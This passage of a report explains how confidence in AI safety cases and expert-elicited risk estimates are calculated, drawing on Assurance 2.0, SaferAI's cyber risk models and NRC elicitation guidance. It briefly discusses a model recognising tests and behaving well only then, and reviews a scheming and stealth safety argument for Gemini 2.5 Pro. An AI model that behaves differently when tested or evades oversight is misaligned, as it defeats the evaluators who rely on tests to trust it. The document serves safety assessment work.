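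Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The parent claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- Staff take the model offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

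Each of the three subclaims depended on evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, which makes six components. The seventh was a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

With illustrative inputs, confidence in the three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%. The product rule, with the seventh component included, gave about 20% confidence in the parent claim. The sum of doubts gave zero, because doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% already add up to 115%.

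The researchers then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall, if the confidence in each were equal. The answer was about 99.3% under either rule. Raising 0.993 to the seventh power gives 0.952, and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%. The results are close because the rules differ only in how they treat several components failing together, which is very rare when each doubt is small and independent.

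An expert who is 99.3% confident expects to be wrong about once in 143 such judgments. People estimating how an organisation will respond to an unfamiliar attack are unlikely to be that accurate, given the overconfidence in the studies O'Hagan describes. The seven components are also only part of a full argument, which Graydon and Holloway note may contain thousands of pieces of evidence and reasoning steps. With just 100 components at 99.3% each, the product rule gives about 50% and the sum of doubts 30%. To reach 95% again, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each component.

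Both rules also penalise developers for being candid. A developer that discloses one more assumption, or splits a vague claim into two precise ones, adds a component and usually lowers its score. A rival that leaves the assumption unstated keeps a higher score even though its system is no safer. Regulators should therefore not rank safety cases by their calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use in 2025 because the calculated confidence at the top of the argument was always very low and hardly reflected the argument's structure.

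### When claims fail together or support each other

Barrett and colleagues point out that detection, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. If the parent claim needs all seven components, a shared cause of failure makes the product rule too pessimistic, because the failures tend to occur together. If all seven components hold or fail together, overall confidence is 99.3%. The true figure therefore lies between 95.1% and 99.3%, if the estimate for each component is right. But an overstretched team is also a reason to lower all seven estimates.

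A shared cause has the opposite effect when several arguments each support the whole claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that some software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault could activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. The product rule would give 85.5%, because it treats the claim as needing both arguments to succeed.

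Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sets of tests support a claim about an AI model, again with 95% and 90% confidence. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the model recognises both sets as tests and behaves well only for that reason. The remaining doubt is then about 2.2%, more than four times the 0.5% it would be if the sets were independent, although confidence in each set has not changed. If the stronger set never fails without the weaker one failing too, the weaker set adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%.

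Developers therefore need evidence that their arguments are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby would record independence as a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that side-claim. With 90% confidence that the two software checks are sufficiently different, they get 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and adding a second check should not make anyone less confident. Multiplying this way assumes that the claim has no support at all if independence fails. An auditor could reasonably accept 95% as the minimum confidence here.

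In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby replace the two general rules with a choice of calculation for each step, depending on how the subclaims are related. They illustrate the choice with three subclaims that have confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims relate to the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relationship is unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
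| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Product, using confidence in each given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest single figure | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and they are independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

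The 76.1% is based on 89% confidence in the second subclaim, given that the first is true, and 95% confidence in the third, given that the first two are. In the average, each percentage applies only to that subclaim's share of the problems.

Doubt about the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the calculation used, even though the three starting figures are almost the same. An auditor who checked every input but not the choice of calculation could miss the most important judgment. The developer should state at each step how it thinks the claims are related, and why.

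Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the shutdown example. The estimate for each activity already assumes that the previous one has succeeded, so multiplying the three is correct even though the activities are not independent. They report the result as 21.772%, which is an example of false precision because the three inputs were invented for illustration.

### Tests of the methods

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence, all older than the 2025 rules. They tried to reproduce an example published by each method's inventors, then changed the example so that the sensible answer was obvious. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. They could not test the other three this way because the published examples were missing or unsuitable.

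One method scores the evidence for and against a claim separately. Graydon and Holloway used it on an argument that engineers had eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 of a system's identified hazards. They then changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, which lowered that hazard's support score from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall claim's support score should also have fallen sharply, since the claim covered every hazard, but it fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 because good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, the overall score dropped to 0.08.

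Another method calculated about 89% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. With only 0.1% confidence in the list, the method still gave 86% confidence in safety. An assessor who is almost certain that the engineers have overlooked hazards has no good reason to be 86% sure that the system is safe.

A third example shows how auditing judgments with a checklist can fail. In one method, assessors rated a record of hazards partly by asking whether there was information on the competence of the staff who compiled it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence, one compiling the record and the other checking it. An assessor could truthfully answer yes to every question and conclude that the record was highly trustworthy, having asked only whether the information existed when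 the question should have been what it showed.

The inventors had little evidence that their methods work. Cyra and Górski compared their method with students' judgments and found typical differences of 0.66 to 1.10 steps, about as large as the inconsistency within each student's own judgments. This is encouraging, but they used the same experiment to set the method's parameters, and agreement between the method and the students does not show that either is right. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts were giving their opinions after a presentation, and nobody measured accuracy.

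Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such examples do not threaten Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate confidence only after accepting the argument as sound. Assessors would reject an argument with a discredited hazard list before calculating anything. If the list were only doubtful, they would multiply their confidence in the rest of the argument by their confidence in the list. With 90% confidence in the rest and 85% in the list, overall confidence would be 76.5%, a much more sensible result than the 89% above.

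This answers the extreme cases better than the moderate ones. Suppose an argument covers 20 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence about 19 of them and 80% about the last. An assessor might well accept the last claim as true, and the average would then be 98%, which hides the weakness almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer can use the numbers to find the 80% within the argument. That works only if the developer discloses the figure for every claim as well as the average. They also suggest applying the older rules as a supplementary check, since one weak claim changes their results a lot.

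Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on the problem that the average depends on how developers divide up hazards. Averaging two claims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in the smaller claims would change to match. Their own method offers a simpler solution because it lets assessors weight each claim by its share of the risk. If the ten small claims together keep the weight of the one they replaced, the result stays at 72.5%. But the weights are also subjective judgments, and a developer could raise its score by giving more weight to the claims with the highest confidence, so the weights need the same documentation as the probabilities.

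Graydon and Holloway also set out what would count as evidence that a method works. Different assessors should reach similar results from the same argument, and acceptable arguments for the same system should not produce very different figures. Across many systems, those given higher confidence should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains worked examples but doesn't test the method in these ways. It shows that their method avoids particular errors, but that doesn't yet give a regulator reason to rely on the method's results when approving a model.

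### Soundness before numbers

An assessor using Assurance 2.0 first checks whether each parent claim follows from its subclaims and side-claims, and whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the lowest claims as true. The assessor then looks for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument or its evidence. The developer must resolve each one or show that the risk of leaving it unresolved is negligible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's original manifesto, recommends recording defeaters and their treatment in the safety case itself. The assessor estimates confidence only after these steps are complete.

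This order matters because a probability cannot repair a gap in the reasoning. A developer may be 99% sure that a model failed a set of hacking exercises, but this does not support the safety case if failing the exercises does not show that the model is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that many rival methods go wrong because they use one calculation to judge the logic, weigh objections and measure the strength of the argument. A high score for one can then make up for a failure in another.

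Under this order, the earlier stages still depend on subjective probability, because somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true. Barrett and colleagues describe this as crossing a predefined threshold of probability or credibility. Two assessors with different thresholds could therefore disagree about whether the same case is sound. If the developer does not disclose its threshold, the most important probability in the argument may be undocumented.

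A high probability can also owe very little to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an invented example in which a piece of software is 98.5% likely to be correct before any testing. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, and faulty software passes 33% of the time. After a pass, confidence rises to 99.5%. That looks like a triumph for the tests, yet they let through a third of faulty systems, and nearly all the confidence was there beforehand. To measure the contribution of the evidence itself, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest

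log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. A large positive value means that the evidence strongly favours the claim. Here a pass is only about three times as likely for correct software as for faulty software.

In their 2026 review of DeepMind's scheming argument, Barrett and colleagues, who included Bloomfield, made the same comparison but reported it in the five verbal categories described earlier. They cite the subjectivity and overlapping evidence already mentioned, and add that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. More exact arithmetic would not have settled either dispute. They found that the evidence gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level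 stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but was weak for real deployment. A single score would have hidden that difference. They did not estimate confidence in the main claim, because the argument still had logical gaps and unresolved defeaters.

Their decision was reasonable, but reviewers can interpret the same category differently. One might call evidence "moderate" if it is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, while another might require ten times. The reviewers could have given each category a rough numerical range without claiming to know the exact value.

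Assurance 2.0's developers give the combined figure a modest role. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for the method, says that assessors use the calculated doubt to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance, but not to make overall decisions. An aircraft's entertainment system, for example, needs less effort than its flight controls, and the figures can help engineers decide where to reduce effort. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems.

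A regulator of frontier AI faces the opposite situation, where the harm could be catastrophic and the risk limit may be a number, such as one in ten million per year. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to state the probability in the claim and argue for it directly. The developer would then have to use evidence about attackers, safeguards and the model to defend a specific estimate of how often harm will occur, instead of calculating its confidence in a general claim that the system is safe.

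## How are experts' estimates turned into a risk figure for an AI model?

A developer that wants to defend a specific estimate of harm has few worked examples to follow. One of the first comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the second paper estimates the yearly worldwide damage in dollars, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers who use AI of a given ability. The arithmetic is simple, but every step involves choices, and some of them can change the result as much as the experts' numbers do.

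### Building the model

The first step is to decide which attacks to count. SaferAI classifies attacks by who carries them out, who suffers them and how they work, which gives about 560 combinations. It modelled nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. This leaves out most new kinds of attack. SaferAI thinks these matter little over the next 12 months, but a developer could use the same reasoning to leave out the attack its model helps with most. A reviewer therefore needs to see the rejected scenarios and the reasons for rejecting them.

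In the second step, the modellers split each scenario into four factors, much like those in the earlier formula for uplift:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Experts estimate the chance that an attacker who has achieved one goal will achieve the next, and the modellers multiply these chances.

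Attackers can reach some goals by more than one route, so the modellers must also decide how the routes combine. For illustration, suppose one route works 30% of the time and another works 40% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who can try both succeeds 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4). An attacker who must commit to one succeeds 30% to 40% of the time, and one who needs both to work succeeds 12% of the time. SaferAI acknowledges that the method leaves out routes that nobody listed. This simplification tends to make the estimated chance of success too low.

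Third, the modellers estimate a baseline for every factor, using attackers who do not use AI. They draw on government and police data, security companies' reports and past cases. These sources are incomplete, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. If the baseline is double what it should be and experts judge AI's effect as a percentage increase, the damage attributed to AI will also be double what it should be.

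An outside expert checks each baseline. To test this check, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave it to one reviewer. SaferAI had raised the chance that attackers could run their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer proposed 60%. It had raised the chance of gaining administrator-level control from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer called "a little high". It had cut the chance of collecting valuable files from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer replied that this step was unlikely to be much of an obstacle.

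The reviewer got the direction of the error right in all three objections. But SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and it reports no comments on the nine genuine values, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer would have objected to those too. A regulator could easily repeat the test without the warning.

The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to indicate how capable the AI is. SaferAI chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The modellers link each factor to one of these benchmarks. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, so linking a factor to the other benchmark could change the result. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet SaferAI had to use them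 for phishing as well.

Benchmarks also go out of date. "State of the art" in SaferAI's results means AI that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench in 2025. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models were solving about 93% of it. A risk figure of this kind should therefore be reported with its date and the benchmark scores behind it.

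### Asking the experts

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for AI models of increasing ability. A typical question is: if this task is the hardest an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop this type of malware? A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts have to infer a range of abilities from one task. In the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI reports that some experts thought the task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

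SaferAI assumed "full access", meaning that no safeguards restrict the attacker, because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models. A developer that wants a figure for its safeguarded product must multiply the risk figure by the chance that attackers obtain the dangerous abilities despite the safeguards, and the safety case must document that judgment too.

SaferAI collects the answers with the IDEA protocol, named after its four steps:

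1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material alone and gives first estimates, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group compares answers and concentrates on the largest disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of estimates. They do not have to agree, or even to change their minds.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The range should cover only the expert's uncertainty about an average, such as the average ransom. Including the variation between individual ransoms as well would make the range far wider.

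SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated a single scenario, in which a criminal group uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. To limit the work, SaferAI did not ask about attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. This omission is defensible because AI could raise the success rate of such a step by at most 18%, but the increases could add up if a scenario has several such steps.

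Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. On a panel of nine, keeping or removing one such answer can noticeably change the total, so the record should show whether the organisers queried it and what they did next.

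### Combining the answers

The sixth step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates a result many times with randomly drawn inputs. SaferAI first turns each expert's best guess and range into a curve showing how likely that expert considers each value. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly damage. After many repetitions, the spread of the figures shows how uncertain the panel is. The modellers can also use the figures to estimate, for example, the probability that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

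Drawing all the factors from the same expert keeps that expert's estimates together. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give a different answer. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. That works out to 1 and 50 successful attacks a year, an average of 25.5. Averaging the inputs first gives 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks, which is about a third lower.

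The developer must also decide which summary of the results to report. The human experts' results for AI-assisted ransomware were so skewed that the mean lay above the middle half of them. SaferAI's cyber paper reports changes in the mean, while its online post plots the median, which is much less sensitive to extreme results. Either can be reasonable, but a developer that chose after seeing both would be tempted to pick the lower one, so regulators should decide in advance which to report.

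### Simulated experts and the nine cyberattack models

At eight weeks each, nine scenarios would have taken the panel well over a year. SaferAI therefore tried replacing the experts with a language model. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks on large companies, and asked for estimates from each point of view. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

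On the ransomware scenario, which people had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model.

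The wording of the instructions may have contributed. The prompts, which Murray and colleagues print in their methodology paper, include the line "Historically you have been overconfident" and an instruction to allow for the time that attackers lose correcting the AI's errors. Both are sensible, but the second favours lower estimates of AI's effect, and the simulated experts often mentioned this kind of delay when explaining low estimates. Running the prompts again without those lines would show how much they affect the estimates. An outsider can suggest this test only because SaferAI published the prompts.

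The results for AI at the 2025 level were as follows:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher, with the largest relative increase |
| Individual or very small group | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| Individual or very small group | Phishing to steal and sell access | Higher |
| Criminal group | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
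| Criminal group | Ransomware against a smaller company | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Higher |
| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The estimates were even higher for AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across all nine models. AI sometimes raised them mainly by attracting more attackers, and sometimes by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

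The two decreases are suspicious, since an attacker whom AI hinders can stop using it. SaferAI gives two explanations. The simulated experts expected some friction, and they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The second effect can lower a result even when the best guess rises. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

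Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and limits of $0.5 million and $9.5 million, which gives a mean of $2.33 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives limits of $0.8 million and $1.8 million, the mean falls to $1.23 million. The estimate of expected damage nearly halves, even though the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack more damaging. A reviewer who saw only the final figure could not detect this.

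SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as which attack steps to defend first, although the strange decreases are a reason for caution in comparisons too.

### Asking about total risk directly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, took a more direct approach in its 2025 study of biological risk from AI. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

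The experts then answered the same question on the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and the median rose to 1.5%. When they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%. The median answer to each question may come from a different person, so the typical expert does not necessarily expect those measures to remove 1.1 percentage points of risk. A regulator would need the change in each expert's estimate to know how effective the experts thought the measures were.

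Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Tests carried out for the study indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. This doesn't refute the 1.5%, which was an estimate of what would follow *if* AI had the capability. It does mean that a reader who combined the 1.5% with the experts' own dates would have badly underestimated the present risk. Safety cases should therefore record separately how likely a capability is and how dangerous it would be, so that new test results can replace the first judgment without disturbing the second. (Whether experts or language models forecast well in general is a question for later.)

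The direct question produces a figure that a regulator can compare with a risk limit, but the figure does not show whether the experts expected more attempts, a better chance of success or worse consequences. SaferAI's method separates these factors, though it requires far more questions.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

Commenting on SaferAI's online post, a reader named Fabien challenged this point. Fabien expected better estimates if experts saw everything known about a model and then estimated the total yearly damage. A formula can leave out considerations that matter more than any of its inputs. For example, more criminals will attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses mount. An expert estimating the total can allow for both effects, but SaferAI's formula holds defences constant and does not link the number of attacks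 to their profitability.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a standard textbook cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in favour of splitting questions up. It conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel the gain. It also worried that experts asked about total damage would picture different situations without realising it. And defenders could not tell from a single total which part of an attack to concentrate on.

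SaferAI and Fabien disagreed most sharply about consensus. SaferAI favoured narrow questions partly because experts agree on them more easily. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, because experts who agree on the narrow facts but not on the total must disagree about how the facts fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might instead be imagining different scenarios when they estimate the total.

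Either explanation could be right in a given case, but Fabien's objection is more serious for an audit. The formula is itself a judgment, usually made by people other than the experts whose names give the result its authority. A simple remedy is to ask each expert for a direct estimate of the total, then show them the total that their narrow answers imply. If an expert believes the yearly damage is $500 million but their answers multiply to $50 million, there is an error in either the answers or the formula.

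SaferAI wants to check its detailed models against direct estimates but has not yet had the time or money to collect them from experts. Until someone runs that comparison, neither side has good evidence specific to AI risk. Fabien also agreed that experts should explain their predictions, with an explicit model if necessary, because explanations make the predictions easier to audit. Developers should report both kinds of estimate and, if the two differ widely, investigate why instead of averaging them.

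### Who should be on the panel, and what remains unsolved

For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues argue that a panel needs biosecurity specialists who can interpret AI test results, people who know biological weapons well enough to judge whether a threat is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well existing barriers perform. The mix of expertise matters more here than in cybersecurity, where a panel can consult decades of incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record against which to check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore particularly emphasise training participants in calibration and drawing out their disagreements in a structured way.

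A developer could follow this advice and still hide how its choice of experts affected the result by reporting only the panel's overall median. If weapons specialists say 0.1% and AI specialists say 2%, the median depends largely on how many of each the developer invited. The record should give the estimates separately for each type of expertise.

Anterola and colleagues also show that the steps can easily produce a figure without a panel. They applied SaferAI's approach to cyber risk using values they chose themselves, and estimated that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 could add $67.9 billion a year in damage. They label these values as illustrative. The result is proportional to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses, which is $500 billion with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that input alone across its range moves the result from about $14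 billion to $136 billion.

To illustrate one part of the calculation, they took success rates from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and applied them to a different attack, the takeover of a company's whole network. They warn that the two attacks have different bottlenecks. When they varied two of the borrowed rates, the estimated chance of success ranged from about 5% to 12%. This illustration did not affect the $67.9 billion figure, but it shows why an expert's number should always be recorded with the question the expert answered.

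For biology, they declined to calculate an expected number of casualties or set a threshold. They found no published exercise that covers a whole attack, estimates each stage separately, starts from an explicit baseline and has support across companies. They were right not to give a number, because a precise-looking threshold would have rested on estimates nobody had yet collected. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, with SaferAI responsible for risk modelling, is working on the problem.

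A workshop of 22 specialists produced a broader list of gaps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare SaferAI's scenarios with a method that uses networks of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds, the subject of Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The workshop paper sorts the open questions into five areas:

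- how to structure a model, and whether to use several at once;
- how much of the possible harm to cover, and in how much detail;
- how to elicit judgments and combine them with other evidence;
- how to validate a model, keep track of its assumptions and update it;
- who should build, check and oversee it.

Several SaferAI employees co-wrote the paper, so its list of problems comes partly from the method's own developers. SaferAI has at least named a prediction that could be checked and found wrong. One of its models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

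## How does nuclear risk assessment document expert judgment?

Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of accidents so rare that most plants will never have one. SaferAI can eventually test one of its predictions against companies' ransomware figures, but nuclear analysts need other ways to make experts' numbers credible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has detailed guidance on obtaining and recording those numbers, much of it written in response to problems in earlier studies.

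### How the guidance developed

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants, gave uncertainty ranges for its accident probabilities. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that those ranges were generally much too narrow. The committee supported the method but could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

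The NRC used formal expert panels in NUREG-1150, a later study of severe accidents. According to *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* (1989), the experts addressed questions that could significantly change the risk estimates and that fault trees, statistics and computer simulation could not resolve. That report presents the expert panels' results and the project staff's results in separate parts, so readers can tell which group made each judgment. A volume of Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* covers a single panel, which considered six questions about events inside the reactor vessel. One was whether heat would break a major coolant pipe before the vessel failed.

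In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, each used experts to estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) reports that the two studies' average results differed significantly, as did the assessments of individual experts within each study. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how future studies should use experts.

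The committee's seven members deliberated for four years. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out their most important conclusion, that the differences between hazard estimates came from procedure and not from technical disagreement. A regulator could therefore receive very different estimates based on much the same science, depending on how the organisers questioned the experts and combined their answers.

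SSHAC wrote its procedures for assessing earthquake hazards. In 2011 the NRC's commissioners asked for guidance covering other subjects, and staff tested a draft in studies of fire-damaged cables, human error and leaking valves. This work led to NUREG-2255, the November 2024 guidance on expert elicitation introduced earlier.

### When experts may stand in for data

The NRC sets three conditions for eliciting expert judgment. There must be a decision to make or a risk model to build, the existing information must be sparse or uncertain, and the elicitation must improve the decision enough to justify its time and cost. Even then, another method of analysis may be better, or the field may have too few experts to form a representative panel. Analysts should collect data instead if they can, and should not choose elicitation only because it is cheaper.

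The NRC had already argued over this with the Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste. In 1989, NRC staff objected that the department's plan relied too heavily on expert judgment as a substitute for quantitative data and analysis. In *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) were particularly concerned that developers might use elicitation as an excuse for not gathering more data. Developers have a financial motive to do so, since drilling boreholes costs more than asking geologists what they would probably show.

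NRC staff must follow the same discipline. If a company's application lacks evidence about a safety system, the reviewer should ask the company for it rather than fill the gap with personal judgment. A reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge should find someone who has it.

### What the panel is meant to represent

The NRC describes the goal of elicitation as capturing the "center, body, and range of the technical community's views". Roughly, this means the central view, the spread of most other views and the outermost ones. The experts need to agree that the final distribution fairly represents what informed specialists believe, including those not on the panel, even if they disagree about the answer itself.

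This goal differs slightly from the one in the NRC's 2018 seismic guidelines, which refer to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". A popular but poorly supported opinion belongs in a survey of the community's views, but it might not be technically defensible. The NRC also cites a 1996 warning by the scientist David Keith that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that it is correct. If eight of ten specialists trained in the same laboratory and share its assumptions, an accurate survey of their views will count any error in those assumptions eight times. The 2018 wording is therefore safer for a regulator, although someone still has to judge which interpretations are defensible.

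NUREG-2255 gives seven principles for expert elicitations of any size. The panel must represent the technical community and consider a broad range of data and models. Its members must take intellectual ownership of the result, which means they speak for themselves, not their employers, and can defend their conclusions. They must avoid conflicts of interest, and they must interact and integrate their judgments, so an organiser cannot just collect numbers by email and average them. The process must be structured, to reduce bias, and transparent.

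### Separate roles and levels of effort

Proponent experts make the judgments and defend them against the others' challenges. Resource experts explain a dataset or model, including its weaknesses, but make no judgments about the question. Technical integrators test the evidence and combine the proponents' judgments, and a lead integrator directs the process and settles disputes. This division prevents people with a strong view from deciding how much that view affects the result.

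Participatory peer reviewers examine the elicitation plan, attend the workshops, challenge how the integrators combine the judgments and write a report at the end. Because they comment while the work is under way, the team can correct a badly worded question before anyone answers it. An ordinary reviewer might find the same fault in the final report, after the experts have left and the money has been spent. Frequent contact with the team can also make reviewers less objective, so the NRC insists that they have a defined role and remain independent.

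Small budgets often force one person to take several roles. The NRC allows this if everyone knows which role the person is playing at a given moment, but acknowledges that people find it hard to switch completely between roles. For example, an expert who has just defended an estimate may not be able to judge it impartially later that day.

SSHAC defined four levels of effort for its studies:

| Level | Main participants | Workshops |
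|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small integration team and peer reviewers | Limited interaction |
| 2 | The same, with resource and proponent experts | None to two |
| 3 | A larger integration team with a lead, resource and proponent experts, a data team and peer reviewers | At least three |
| 4 | A panel of evaluator experts and a separate team that facilitates and integrates, with the other roles as at level 3 | At least three, for all participants |

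Originally, peer reviewers at levels 1 and 2 joined only late in the study. Since 2018 the NRC has called for participatory review at every level. All four levels have the same goal, and a regulator chooses a higher level when it needs more assurance that the study has met that goal. NUREG-2255 leaves the choice more open. It says the project team should match the effort to the complexity and safety significance of the question, within the available resources. The NRC writes there that a higher level "presumably" produces a judgment with higher confidence. The hedge is appropriate, since the effect has not been measured.

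### The ten steps

The process in NUREG-2255 has ten steps:

1. Define the problem, the assumptions and the questions.
2. Form the expert panel.
3. Write a project plan.
4. Assemble the data and give them to all the experts.
5. Make sure that the experts understand the questions in the same way.
6. Train the experts and run a pilot.
7. Elicit each expert's judgments.
8. Integrate the judgments.
9. Document the process and results.
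10. Conduct participatory peer review, alongside all the other steps.

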